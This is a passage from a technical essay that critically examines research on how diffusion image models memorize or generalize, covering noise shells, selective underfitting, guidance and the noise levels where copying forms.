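For the same 95% guarantee, this puts a noised copy between $62.0\sigma_t$ and $65.9\sigma_t$ from its original. Dodson and colleagues mostly use $c = 5$, which gives a 98.65% guarantee and a shell from $61.7\sigma_t$ to $66.3\sigma_t$. The correction matters for the argument about sampling because an input $88\sigma_t$ from the nearest training image is far outside the thin shell but well inside the printed region.

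### Why the target points to one image

Whether a noisy input reveals its source depends on how much the noised versions of different images overlap. Song and colleagues measure this with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of $\sqrt{pq}$ for two densities $p$ and $q$. It is 1 if the densities are identical and 0 if they never overlap. For two Gaussians of equal width, completing the square gives a simple formula. With centres $a$ and $b$ and midpoint $m$,

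$$\frac{\|z-a\|^2 + \|z-b\|^2}{4\sigma_t^2} = \frac{\|z-m\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\|a-b\|^2}{8\sigma_t^2}.$$

The first term on the right is the exponent of a Gaussian around the midpoint, which integrates to one. The second does not depend on $z$. Two training images at distance $D$ have noised centres $\alpha_t D$ apart, so their overlap is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha_t^2 D^2}{8\sigma_t^2}\right).$$

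Song and colleagues take the largest overlap coefficient over all pairs, which belongs to the closest pair. They computed it in the compressed space for a single ImageNet class, red pandas, and found it near zero for $t$ up to about 0.8. For the coefficient to be below 0.01 at $t = 0.8$, the closest pair must be at least 24 apart. Other classes may contain closer pairs, and exact duplicates have an overlap of 1 at every noise level. With duplicates, however, the target still points to one picture, because the copies are identical.

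Even if the overlap between every pair is tiny, a million tiny contributions could add up and keep any single image from dominating. For two positive numbers $a$ and $b$, $ab/(a+b)$ is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{ab}$. Applying this to every pair of densities shows that the average posterior weight on images other than the source is at most $(N-1)/2$ times the largest overlap. If the closest pair has $D = 60$, for example, then with ImageNet's 1.28 million images the bound at $t = 0.8$ is about four in ten million. (For comparison, two random images would be about 90 apart if each of the 4,096 numbers varied independently with variance 1.) Just above $t = 0.85$ the bound exceeds one and is no longer informative. This is consistent with the isotropic formula's upper limit of 0.92 on the collapse time.

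Below that level, the posterior at a noised training image puts almost all its weight on the source image $x_i$. The empirical denoiser therefore returns $x_i$, and the empirical score is almost exactly $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$, the training target for that image. The network in principle has to average over all the images that could have produced an input, but at most noise levels there is only one candidate, so the task on each shell is to map every point to the image at its centre.

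The weights can favor one image this strongly even when the distances differ very little. Dodson and colleagues show that, in the unshrunken notation, if another image is at distance $D$ from the source, the logarithm of the ratio between its weight and the source's is Gaussian with mean $-D^2/2\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $D/\sigma$. If $D = 10\sigma$, the noisy input is typically $64\sigma$ from its source and $64.8\sigma$ from the other image, a difference of about 1%, but the typical weight ratio is $e^{-50}$. This input lies on both shells by the criterion of Dodson and colleagues, so shells can cross without making the target ambiguous.

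Their calculations for CIFAR-10 show the same concentration. For 20 pictures from a random set of 1,000, they calculated the noise level below which the source has more than 95% of the weight with probability 0.95. This level averages $\sigma = 2.25$, or $t = 0.69$, close to where the average largest weight reaches 0.95 in their measurements. For all 50,000 pictures at $\sigma = 1.5$, or $t = 0.6$, they calculated a lower bound on the cosine between the direction to the source and the direction given by the exact average over all pictures. The bound averages 0.94 and holds with an average probability of 0.94.

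### Sampling leaves the shells

To find out whether a sampler stays on the shells, Song and colleagues use the ratio

$$r_\star(z,t) = \frac{\min_i \|z - \alpha_t x_i\|}{\sigma_t\sqrt{d}},$$

the distance to the nearest shrunken training image divided by the shell radius. An input on a shell has a ratio of about 1. In 4,096 dimensions the spread for training inputs is only about 0.01, so even a ratio of 1.1 is a large departure.

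The experiment uses SiT-XL, a large diffusion transformer, trained on ImageNet. It tracks 100 training images as noise is added and 100 sampling runs as noise is removed, measuring the ratio at 100 noise levels. The ratio stays near 1 for the noised training images. It also starts near 1 for the sampling runs, because at $t = 1$ every training image has shrunk to the origin and all the shells coincide, but it rises above 1 soon after sampling begins.

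A sampler with the exact empirical score would stay on the shells, because its states have the same distribution at every noise level as the noised training images. Zhou and colleagues use this reasoning to describe memorization, placing each sampling state on at least one shell. In a trained model, however, the states leave the shells early in the run. This matters for selective underfitting because a run that starts on the shells can leave them only if the learned score differs from the empirical score while the run is still inside. The model must therefore misfit the empirical score somewhat in the supervision region at high noise, though the shells are so thin that a small misfit can be enough.

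Training almost never evaluates the network at the points these runs visit. In 4,096 dimensions, the probability that a noised copy lands at least 1.1 times the shell radius from its source is below $10^{-17}$. The standard training run of Song and colleagues draws about 100 million noised copies (400,000 steps of 256 images each), so it would almost certainly not include one that far away.

The empirical score is the unique minimizer of the training loss, but this uniqueness has limited practical effect because the loss gives almost no weight to inputs outside the shells. Dodson and colleagues state the limiting case as a theorem. They replace the Gaussian noise with uniform noise inside the shell and assume that no two shells touch, which on CIFAR-10 requires $\sigma$ below about 0.2. Any function that maps each shell to its own image then has zero loss, whatever values it takes elsewhere.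 Infinitely many functions do this, and only the network and the training procedure determine which one results. At higher noise the shells cross and the theorem no longer applies as stated, but inputs outside the shells are still so improbable that the loss barely constrains the network's behaviour there.

### The guidance paradox

Song and colleagues have a separate argument that sampling happens away from the training inputs. It comes from *classifier-free guidance*, a standard way to make a model follow a class label or a prompt more closely. During training, the programmer occasionally withholds the label, so that one network learns both a conditional score $s^c$ for class $c$ and an unconditional score $s^\varnothing$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

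$$s_{\text{guided}} = s^\varnothing + w\,(s^c - s^\varnothing), \qquad w > 1.$$

At a noised training picture of a red panda, the unconditional empirical score points toward a weighted average of all ImageNet images, while the conditional score points toward a weighted average of the red pandas only. Both averages put nearly all their weight on the original picture, so the two scores are almost the same, and guidance, which amplifies their difference, has almost no effect. The scores differ noticeably only near pure noise, where the conditional score points toward the average red panda and the unconditional score points toward the average of the whole data set.

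Guidance has a strong effect on images in practice, which is hard to explain if the network has learned the empirical score. Song and colleagues call this a paradox and resolve it by arguing that the network has learned the empirical score where it was trained, while the sampler uses the network elsewhere. They measured $\|s^c - s^\varnothing\|$, the size of the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, at 100 noise levels with 200 inputs at each. The difference between the empirical scores at noised training images nearly vanishes over most of the schedule, but the difference between the learned scores along sampling runs does not.

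This comparison changes both the score function and the location, so it can't separate their effects. Location alone could account for much of the result. Away from the shells, the training image nearest to the input may belong to a class other than $c$. The unconditional empirical score points to that image, while the conditional one points to the nearest image of class $c$. Suppose the two images are 80 apart and each has nearly all the weight in its own average. At $t = 0.5$ the scores then differ by a vector of length $\alpha_t \cdot 80/\sigma_t^2 = 160$. The unconditional score itself has a length of about 175 if the nearest image is 60 away from the underlying clean picture. Guidance would therefore have a large effect at such an input even with the exact empirical scores. The paradox is good evidence that samplers do not stay at noised training images, but it is weaker evidence about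 what the network has learned elsewhere.

### A new photograph leaves the shells too

Song and colleagues argue that a diffusion model's inputs have different distributions during training and generation, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the training and test data come from the same distribution. The ratio $r_\star$ shows that the sampler's inputs differ from noised *training images*. It does not show whether they also differ from noised versions of other images from the same distribution as the training set. Testing that requires a control group of real photographs that were not in the training set.

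Let $x$ be such a photograph and let its nearest training image $x_j$ be at distance $D$. After noising $x$, the squared distance to the shrunken training image is

$$\|\alpha_t(x - x_j) + \sigma_t\epsilon\|^2 = \alpha_t^2D^2 + \sigma_t^2\|\epsilon\|^2 + 2\alpha_t\sigma_t\,\epsilon\cdot(x-x_j).$$

The middle term is about $\sigma_t^2 d$. The last one is small because random noise in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. With $D = 60$ and $t = 0.5$, the three terms are 900, about 1,024, and something on the order of 30. Dropping the last and dividing by the squared shell radius gives

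$$r \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{\alpha_t^2 D^2}{\sigma_t^2 d}} .$$

The table applies this formula to a new photograph in 4,096 dimensions whose nearest training image is 60 away. The last column gives the photograph's distance beyond the shell radius as a multiple of $0.7\sigma_t$, the spread of the training inputs.

| Time $t$ | Ratio $r$ | Standard deviations beyond the shell radius |
|---|---|---|
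| 0.9 | 1.005 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 127 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 680 |

A real photograph, noised in the same way as the training images, therefore leaves the shells at around $t = 0.8$ and is far outside them for most of the schedule. The states of a perfect sampler for the true distribution would do the same, because they have the same distribution as noised real photographs. We should therefore expect the early departure that Song and colleagues observed from both ideal and flawed models.

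A sampler must leave the shells to produce a new image. If a run ends at an image a distance $D$ from the training set, its ratio grows like $D/(\sigma_t\sqrt{d})$, without limit, as the noise vanishes. If the ratio stays near 1, the distance to the nearest training image shrinks along with $\sigma_t\sqrt{d}$, and the run ends on that image. Every run that produces a new image therefore reaches ratios above 1, whether the image is a good photograph or static, so such ratios do not show that the sampler has departed from the data distribution.

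Dodson and colleagues measured the control directly on CIFAR-10. They define *coverage* as the probability that a noised image from the true distribution falls on at least one training shell, and estimated it with held-out pictures in 350 trials, each with a fresh set of 1,000 training pictures. As the noise decreases, coverage drops sharply from high to low. They also prove a lower bound on coverage that depends only on the held-out picture's distance to its nearest training picture, relative to the noise. On CIFAR-10 this bound is nearly indistinguishable from the measured curve, which supports using only the nearest neighbour in the calculation above. With their shell width and 4,096 dimensions, a noised photograph typically leaves the nearest shell when $\sigma$ falls below about $D/17$, which for $D = 60$ is $\sigma = 3.5$, or $t = 0.78$.

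The word "extrapolation" can therefore mislead. In supervised learning, a test photograph is not in the training set either, but researchers still say it comes from the same distribution. The region outside the shells includes all the inputs on which a diffusion model would have to perform well to pass an ordinary held-out test, as well as vast areas that no noised photograph would ever reach. Song and colleagues also run the sampler to identify the extrapolation region in their measurements, so their averages over that region include the first few states, which are still on the shells.

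The regions are still distinct after this correction. The network receives almost no training where the sampler goes, even if the sampler goes only where noised photographs would be. But we can't tell from the shells whether the sampler's states look like noised photographs or like something else.

### Comparing sampling states with held-out photographs

The length of a sampling state gives a crude check on whether the model is being queried where it was trained. Adding noise increases an image's squared length by about $\sigma^2 d$, in the unshrunken notation. *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) tracks the lengths of real images as noise is added and of synthetic ones as a sampler removes it, and finds a close match. A sampler's states can therefore have the right length even when they lie outside every training shell. But a picture with the right length can still have entirely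 the wrong content.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, compared content and included the held-out photographs that the ratio $r_\star$ omits. They used EDM2-S, a small version of a strong image model, trained on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. They collected noised training images, noised validation images, and intermediate states from normal sampling runs, all at matched noise levels. They then ran the network once on each input to get its estimate of the clean image.

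They then passed each guess through DINOv2, a network that turns images into feature vectors, and computed its average cosine similarity to the 20 most similar real images of the same class. They did this once with training images as the reference and once with validation images. They left each image out of its own comparison because a noised training image would otherwise match its own original. They compared features because a sampling state has no clean original from which to measure reconstruction error.

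At high noise, the guesses are too blurry to tell apart. Once recognizable features appear, guesses from the sampling states are less similar to real images than guesses from noised training images or noised held-out photographs, for both reference sets. The sampling states therefore differ from noised held-out photographs as well as from noised training images, which the ratio $r_\star$ could not establish.

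The comparison is easiest to interpret at low noise, where a guess from a noised photograph is nearly the photograph itself and a guess from a sampling state is nearly the finished synthetic image. The gap there means that synthetic images resemble real ones less than real ones resemble each other. Kaiser and Kollmann conclude that sampling runs do not fully reach the true data. This conclusion assumes that the reference images represent the data well and that DINOv2 similarity reflects closeness to it.

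The feature gap narrows with longer training and larger models, as an error in the model should. The departure from the shells is different, because a perfect generalizing model would have no feature gap, but its ratios $r_\star$ would still rise far above 1.

At the same time, the sampling states lean toward the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann subtract a guess's similarity to validation images from its similarity to training images. For sampling states this difference is positive, and it is largest at low noise. It grows with training time and model size, while similarity to the validation images does not fall. The states thus become more like real photographs in general, but even more like the training photographs. The lean persists for every number of neighbours they tried, but they caution that its size may depend on the features, sampler and reference images.

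All these comparisons use the network's predictions, not its noisy inputs. A gap in the features can arise because the sampler has reached an unusual input or because the network responds badly to an ordinary one, and we cannot tell from the measurement which cause is responsible.

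## Does the model fit the training score in one region and not the other?

The empirical score has a formula, so one can compute it at any input and compare it with the network's output. Song and colleagues did this in both regions and concluded that the network underfits only in the extrapolation region, a pattern they call *selective underfitting*.

### Two claims about the misfit

Song and colleagues contrast this with *global underfitting*, the view that a network learns to approximate the empirical score "over the entire data space" but misses it because of its architecture, smoothness or training. They attribute the global view to several earlier papers. On that view, one has to explain how the network misses the score, and Song and colleagues say one must also ask where it does.

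*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes new images to "approximation errors" relative to the empirical denoiser, but it never claims that the errors are the same everywhere. It treats noised training images and sampling states separately, and its results differ between the two. On noised training images with little noise, a denoiser that sees only small patches of the picture gives nearly the same output as the empirical denoiser. On sampling states below about $\sigma = 3$, patch denoisers match the trained network better than the empirical denoiser does.

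Marion and Wu group the existing explanations by cause into network capacity, optimization and architecture. Any of these could produce a misfit that varies from region to region. So earlier researchers did not so much defend "global underfitting" as leave open whether the misfit was the same everywhere. Song and colleagues themselves call the earlier view "incomplete" in their conference abstract, not wrong.

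Song and colleagues predict that as a network improves, its error in approximating the empirical score falls in one region and rises in the other. If the network approximated the empirical score everywhere, with an error that shrank as it improved, the error would fall in both regions.

### The score error in each region

They tested this on ImageNet with four sizes of the same diffusion transformer, SiT-S, B, L and XL. For each size, they averaged the squared difference between the learned and empirical scores at 100 random times between 0 and 1, first over 1,000 noised training images and then over 1,000 sampling runs. From the smallest model to the largest, the error falls on noised training images and rises on states reached during sampling.

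The average uses a weight of $t^2/(1-t)^2$. Substituting the formula that links scores to denoisers gives

$$\frac{t^2}{(1-t)^2}\,\|s_\theta - s_\star\|^2 = \frac{\|D_\theta - D_\star\|^2}{t^2},$$

where $D_\theta$ is the network's guess at the clean image and $D_\star$ is the empirical denoiser's. On noised training images, the average of this quantity is just the training loss minus the constant that no network can reduce. The falling curve therefore means that larger models reach a lower training loss, which is what anyone would expect under either view. The rising curve has to carry the argument.

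Late in a sampling run toward a new image $x$, the network's prediction is close to $x$, while the empirical denoiser returns the nearest training image. If that training image is a distance $D$ from the prediction, the weighted error is about $D^2/t^2$. For $D = 60$, that is 14,400 at $t = 0.5$ and 360,000 at $t = 0.1$. A sampler with the exact population score would have the same error. A large error outside the shells, like a ratio $r_\star$ above 1, is unavoidable for any model that generates new images, so it isn't evidence that the model failed to learn something it should have.

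The error could rise with model size for a reason unrelated to underfitting. For isotropic data in 4,096 dimensions, a washed-out output near the average image is about 64 from a typical training image, while a sharp new one is about 90 away. The squared distance is twice as large for the sharp image, although neither output is a copy. Larger SiT models make better images, so their error could rise for this reason alone if each model was evaluated on its own sampling runs.

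Song and colleagues write that the sampling states come from "a pretrained model" but do not specify whether all four sizes used the same states. Shared states would make the rise much better evidence that the learned function itself changes with size.

The random times also affect the comparison. $D^2/t^2$ grows so fast near $t = 0$ that its average over all times is infinite, so an estimate from 100 random times depends mostly on the few smallest. Two sets of times could easily give averages that differ several-fold. The comparison is sound only if the four models also used the same times, or if something else limited the contribution of the smallest ones.

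### Do noised training images return to themselves?

To show that the remaining error in the supervision region is small, Song and colleagues took 200 training images, noised each to 21 levels from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, and let SiT-XL denoise them from there. They recorded how often the training image nearest to the result was the original. For $t$ below about 0.8, the runs consistently returned to the original. They conclude that the model has almost perfectly learned the empirical score in this region and has memorized the images.

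The experiment can't support that conclusion without a control, because a model that knew only the population would pass the same test. In the isotropic case, a sampler with the exact population score shrinks its input by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, so a run that starts at $x_i + \sigma\epsilon$ ends at

$$y = \frac{x_i + \sigma\epsilon}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|y - x_i\|^2 = 2d\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

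At $t = 0.8$, where $\sigma = 4$, the endpoint is about 79 from the original and about 86 from the nearest of the 1.28 million other training images. The test counts this as a return because the original is nearest, even though the endpoint looks nothing like it and the sampler has no information about any particular training image. The sampler would keep passing up to about $t = 0.9$, which is further than SiT-XL did.

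The returned images that Song and colleagues show do look like the originals, but that is not decisive either, because real images vary mostly in a limited number of directions. If all the variance lay in 100 directions, the population sampler started at $t = 0.5$ would end only about 10 from the original, while the nearest other training image would typically be about 60 away. A good denoiser recovers a picture from a moderately noisy version whether or not the picture was in its training data.

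Song and colleagues point out that returns become rare at about the noise level where the shells begin to overlap. One would expect roughly this under either score, because at that noise level one can also no longer tell which source a noisy input came from.

The missing control would be to noise 200 photographs that were not in the training set, denoise them in the same way, and measure how close each result comes to its original. If the model had memorized its training images, they would return closer to their originals than the held-out images would. At low noise, the two scores nearly agree on both kinds of input, so even a model that has memorized should show little difference there.

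### A case with a known population score

Song and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the population score is known. They drew 100 training points from a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions and trained a plain neural network with 10 layers of width 1,000 for 20,000 steps. Every 100 steps they compared its score with both the empirical and the population score.

The learned score converged to the empirical score on noised training points, while its distance from the population score levelled off. On average over inputs drawn from the Gaussian itself, the learned score approached the population score. These results are better evidence for selective underfitting than either ImageNet experiment, because the first distinguishes fitting the empirical score from merely denoising well, and the second uses fresh draws from the population, a control that the return experiment lacks.

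The experiment also tests a slightly different claim. Its outside inputs are not states of a sampling run, so it shows a difference between training points and new points from the same distribution, but does not test what happens where the sampler goes. A network with millions of weights, fitted to 2,000 numbers, can also match the empirical score far more easily than an image model can. The paper also gives the population score as $-z_t/\sigma_t$, but on the default schedule it should be $-z_t/(\alpha_t^2+\sigma_t^2)$. This is presumably a slip in the write-up, but the comparison would be wrong if the code contained the same error.

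Song and colleagues compare this pattern to benign overfitting in classifiers, but only as a structural analogy, because a diffusion model's training loss can't reach zero. In *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) object to the underlying idea. They prove that, for any architecture, a learned score can be nearly exact on both noised training examples and noised draws from the population only if the number of training examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

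The theorem holds because the score determines what the sampler produces. The sampler's output must be distributed almost like the training set if the score is nearly exact on noised training examples, and almost like the population if the score is nearly exact on noised population draws. Both can be true only if the training set is close to the population. In the simplest version of the theorem, "nearly exact" means that the total squared score error over the whole schedule is at most $1/32$ in each case.

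That threshold is very strict, and relaxing it changes the answer. Imagine a source that returns a training image with probability $\eta$ and a fresh draw from the population otherwise. Write $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$ for the densities of the noised training set and the noised population. The score of the source, after noising, is

$$s = w\,s_\star + (1-w)\,s_{\text{pop}}, \qquad w = \frac{\eta\,\hat p_t}{\eta\,\hat p_t + (1-\eta)\,p_t}.$$

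The formula describes selective underfitting. On the shells at low noise, $\hat p_t$ is so much larger than $p_t$ that $w$ is close to 1, and the score is nearly the empirical score. Away from the shells, $w$ is close to 0, and the score is nearly the population score.

Its errors are small on both sides. A standard identity bounds its total squared score error by $\log(1/\eta)$ on noised training examples and by $\log(1/(1-\eta))$ on noised population draws. When $\eta$ is one in a million, these bounds are 13.8 and about a millionth. The population score has a total error of about 18,800 on noised training examples in the isotropic 4,096-dimensional case, with 1.28 million examples and noise down to $\sigma = 0.01$. So there is a function that fits the noised training examples more than a thousand times better than the population score does, yet only one in a million of the images it generates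 is a copy. The theorem of Farghly and colleagues rules out a near-perfect fit on both sides, but it allows this function.

Their experiments suggest that gradient descent often does not find such a function. They trained U-Nets, a common convolutional design, to convergence on a subset of CIFAR-10. As they widened the networks, the samples went from poor, to new and reasonable, to copies of training images, while the test error fell and then rose. In these networks, fitting the training examples more closely eventually made the score less accurate elsewhere.

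### How far trained models remain from the minimum

The claim that a model does not underfit in the supervision region is about an absolute error, and one can check it by comparing the training loss with the lowest value any network could reach. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, estimate that minimum. For a network that predicts the clean image, in the unshrunken notation, it is

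$$J_\star(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|D_\star(x + \sigma\epsilon,\sigma)\|^2,$$

with $x$ a random training image. This is the average variance that remains among the possible source images once one has seen the noisy input.

Computing the training score exactly means comparing every noisy input with the whole training set. To save time, Xu and colleagues use random subsets that always include the true source, since at low noise a subset without it would give a badly wrong average. But always including the source makes the task look easier than it is, so they reduce its weight. At one intermediate noise level on CIFAR-10, this correction cut the estimator's error from 55% to 4%.

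The minimum training loss is close to zero below a critical noise level, which depends on the data set, and rises quickly toward the variance of the data above it. Below the critical level, nearly all of a model's training loss therefore comes from its misfit to the empirical denoiser. Most of the standard CIFAR-10 models that Xu and colleagues trained have a large gap between their loss and the minimum for $\log\sigma$ from about $-2$ to 2 ($t$ from 0.12 to 0.88). They conclude that these models are still not overfitted to the optimal solution.

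They also list the training loss at four noise levels for one of the models, which was trained with the DDPM recipe. The loss at the highest noise level is close to the variance of the pixels, so the last column gives the other losses as a share of that loss.

| $\sigma$ | Time $t$ | Training loss | Share of the loss at $\sigma = 55$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.98 | 0.230 | 100% |
| 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.130 | 57% |
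| 1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 11% |
| 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.0026 | 1% |

At $\sigma = 7.4$, some of the loss is unavoidable. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, however, the source image has nearly all the posterior weight, so a network that had learned the empirical denoiser would have a loss near zero. The model's loss is 0.025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.16 per colour value on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The model denoises well but has not learned the exact solution. Since the inputs are noised training images, this misfit is inside the supervision region.

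Niedoba and colleagues found the same by comparing networks, including convolutional and transformer designs, directly with the empirical denoiser. They used 10,000 noised CIFAR-10 training images at each of 150 noise levels. The networks' outputs were close to the empirical denoiser's at the lowest and highest noise levels, but far from them for $\sigma$ between about 0.3 and 10. Around $\sigma = 3$, different architectures deviated from the empirical denoiser in similar ways.

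The networks' agreement with the empirical denoiser at the lowest and highest noise levels is weak evidence that they fit the training set in particular, because the empirical and population denoisers nearly agree there too. At very low noise, for example, both return roughly the input. On noised training images, the two differ much only at intermediate noise levels, where the networks fail to match the empirical denoiser.

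How well a network fits the shells also depends on how many there are. In *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its velocity error on noised training images. With 10 images, the network was close to the exact solution. The fit worsened as the training set grew, mainly near $t = 0.85$ and near $t = 0$, the clean end. The worse fit near $t = 0$ seems to conflict with the small errors that Niedoba and colleagues found at low noise, but velocity error is denoiser error divided by $t$, so a small denoiser error there becomes a much larger velocity error.

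Bertrand and colleagues infer from this that new images arise when the network fails to approximate the exact solution at noised training inputs. Song and colleagues claim nearly the opposite about that region. The two groups used different data and models, and larger transformers may well fit their shells better. However, the amount of training gives no reason to expect this. The CIFAR-10 models of Xu and colleagues processed 200 million images, or about 4,000 passes through the data, while the default ImageNet run of Song and colleagues makes about 80 passes. Song and colleagues also report the error in the supervision region only as an average over all times, which can fall with model size even if a substantial misfit remains at intermediate noise.

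## At which noise levels does memorization form?

A network can differ greatly from the empirical denoiser at some noise levels and still generate almost only copies of training images. Dodson and colleagues therefore distinguish copying by a whole sampling run from copying by the denoiser at one noise level. *Trajectory-level memorization*, the usual kind, occurs when a run from pure noise ends at a near-copy of a training image. To measure *per-noise-level memorization*, they add noise of a fixed strength to a held-out image, run the denoiser once, and check whether the output is a near-copy of a training image. Both measurements use the one-third test.

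The experiment compares three denoisers on CIFAR-10. Two are EDM networks, one trained on all 50,000 training images and the other on the first 1,000. The third is the exact empirical denoiser for those same 1,000 images.

| Denoiser | Sampling runs that end in a copy | Copies after one application to a held-out picture |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 50,000 pictures | 0% | None at any noise level |
| Network, 1,000 pictures | 92.2% | Peak of about 26% for $\sigma$ between 1.1 and 5.3, almost none at very low noise |
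| Exact, 1,000 pictures | 100% (from theory, not measured) | Rising as the noise falls, nearly 100% below $\sigma = 0.3$ |

The small-data network copies a training image in 92% of its runs, although a single application of the denoiser copies one at most about a quarter of the time. A run applies the denoiser many times, and each output biased toward a training image moves the next input toward that image, so a small bias can grow. The one-step test also starts from a held-out image, and unless the noise is very strong, the input still contains information about that image, which keeps the output away from the training set.

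A held-out picture with a little noise on it is still recognizable, and any competent denoiser returns it almost unchanged. The low rate at low noise therefore shows that the small-data network does not replace a new picture with a training picture, but it does not measure how closely the network fits the training pictures themselves at that noise level.

The exact denoiser does output copies of training pictures, but only at surprisingly low noise. On noised *training* pictures, one image already has about 95% of the posterior weight at $\sigma = 2.25$, because a noised training picture tends to be closest to its own original. A held-out picture has no original in the set, so several training pictures at similar distances can share the weight, sometimes even at much lower noise. If two images share all the weight, the output counts as a copy only when one of them has more than three quarters.

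### Exchanging one network for another

One-step copying and trajectory-level copying could peak together without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Dodson and colleagues generated 256 images with one network but switched to the other within a chosen range of noise levels. The table gives the share of images that were copies.

| Range in which the other network takes over | Rest of the run: 1,000-picture network | Rest of the run: 50,000-picture network |
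|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| $\sigma$ above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| $\sigma$ from 0.14 to 8.4 | 0.0% | 92.2% |
| $\sigma$ below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0.0% |

The network used between $\sigma = 0.14$ and 8.4 ($t$ from 0.12 to 0.89) completely determines the outcome. The exact boundaries are less certain, because an appendix gives them as 0.06 and 5.3, a shift of one step at each end of the 18-step sampler.

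The range of noise levels that matter is also wider than the peak in one-step copying. Exchanging the networks only for steps 7 to 10, which run from $\sigma = 5.3$ down to 1.1, only partly changed the outcome. The levels between 1.1 and 0.14 must also matter, even though there is less copying there in the one-step test. One likely reason is that a run that will end in a copy is by then much closer to a training image than any held-out image is, and the one-step test doesn't include such inputs.

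Bertrand and colleagues independently ran a similar exchange, with the exact solution in place of a second network. Their sampler follows the exact velocity field from pure noise to a switching point, then the learned one. They measured the distance of 256 generated images to the training set with LPIPS, which compares the features a pretrained network extracts from two images. When the switch came at $\sigma = 4$ ($t = 0.8$) or earlier in the run, the images were as far from the training set as the learned network's own. When it came at $\sigma = 1.5$ ($t = 0.6$) or later, they were almost the same as the exact solution's images, which are training images. The exact field thus determines which training image a run will reproduce somewhere between these two noise levels, and after that even a network that normally generates new images will reproduce it almost exactly.

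In these experiments, the low-noise steps preserve new images only because the networks depart from the exact denoiser there. If Dodson and colleagues had used the exact denoiser for the 1,000 training pictures at $\sigma < 0.14$, it would have turned the 50,000-picture network's new images into copies, since at low noise it maps nearly every input to the nearest training picture. The small-data network instead denoises the new image it receives. It never trained on such inputs, because they lie far outside its training shells. This is good evidence for selective underfitting at low noise, and it comes from a network that copies more than 90% of the time when used alone.

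### Two conditions for copying

Dodson and colleagues explain the middle range of noise levels with two quantities. When the largest posterior weight at a noised training image is high, the training target is a single image rather than an average. When shell coverage is high, most noised held-out images fall on a training shell, so the network has trained on the kind of input a good sampler would give it.

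At high noise, coverage is high but no image dominates, so the network learns an average of the training images rather than copying any one of them. At low noise, one image dominates, but the shells reach almost none of the noised held-out pictures. Between these levels is a band, which Dodson and colleagues call the danger zone, where coverage and the dominance of a single image are both high. In this band, the network learns to return single training images at inputs that sampling runs visit.

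They give a theorem for the posterior weight. Let $r$ be the distance from a training image to its nearest neighbour in a set of $N$ images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the image keeps a weight of at least $q$ on its own noised copies whenever

$$\sigma \le \frac{r}{b}, \qquad b = z + \sqrt{z^2 + 2\log\frac{Nq}{1-q}},$$

where $z$ is the value that a draw from a standard bell curve exceeds with probability $\delta/N$. The proof uses the Gaussian distribution of the log weight ratio between two images. If every other image has less than $(1-q)/(qN)$ times the weight of the source, then together they have less than $(1-q)/q$ times its weight, and the source keeps at least $q$. The $N$ in $\delta/N$ allows for the chance that any one of the others breaks the limit.

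For 1,000 images, $q = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $b$ is 9.8. The threshold of $\sigma = 2.25$ is an average over 20 CIFAR-10 images, so the average distance to their nearest neighbours was $2.25 \times 9.8 \approx 22$.

The theorem also has a part for high noise. Let $d_K$ be the distance to the $K$-th nearest neighbour. The weight is at most $q$, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, if for some $K$

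$$\sigma \ge \frac{d_K}{a_K}, \qquad a_K = -z_K + \sqrt{z_K^2 + 2\log\frac{Kq}{1-q}},$$

with $z_K$ the value that a bell-curve draw exceeds with probability $\delta/K$. For $q = 0.6$, this threshold averages 22.54 over the 20 pictures. The theorem thus guarantees a dominant image below $\sigma = 2.25$ and the lack of one above 22.54, and leaves a tenfold range in between undecided. The upper threshold is cautious because it requires all $K$ neighbours to keep their share of the weight at the same time.

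The spacing of 22 also indicates roughly where the danger zone lies. With 3,072 numbers per picture and the shell width that Dodson and colleagues use, a noised held-out picture typically leaves its nearest shell at $\sigma = D/16$, where $D$ is its distance to the nearest training picture. This is about 1.4 if $D$ is also 22. At $\sigma = 2.25$, about 97% of the picture's noised copies still lie on the shell, while at $\sigma = 1$ fewer than 1% do. Both conditions therefore hold from about 1.4 to 2.25. Real pictures are unevenly spaced, which widens the zone and blurs its edges. For a set of 2,000 car pictures, Dodson and colleagues found that the weight and coverage curves cross near $\sigma = 1.9$, and they took the zone to run from 1 to 5.

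But geometry alone can't explain why the large-data network does not copy. With 50,000 pictures, $b$ rises only from 9.8 to 11.8, still well below 16. Closer neighbours lower both limits of the band, so it moves toward lower noise and narrows somewhat, but it does not disappear. The 50,000-picture network had such a band during training and still copied nothing at any noise level. Copying can form at noise levels where weight and coverage are both high. Whether it does depends on how closely the network fits its target there, and Bertrand and colleagues found that this fit gets worse as the number of images grows.

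The theory for high noise explains why the exchange above $\sigma = 8.4$ made no difference. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the data and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix. As the noise grows, the ideal denoiser approaches the linear function

$$\mu + \Sigma\left(\Sigma + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

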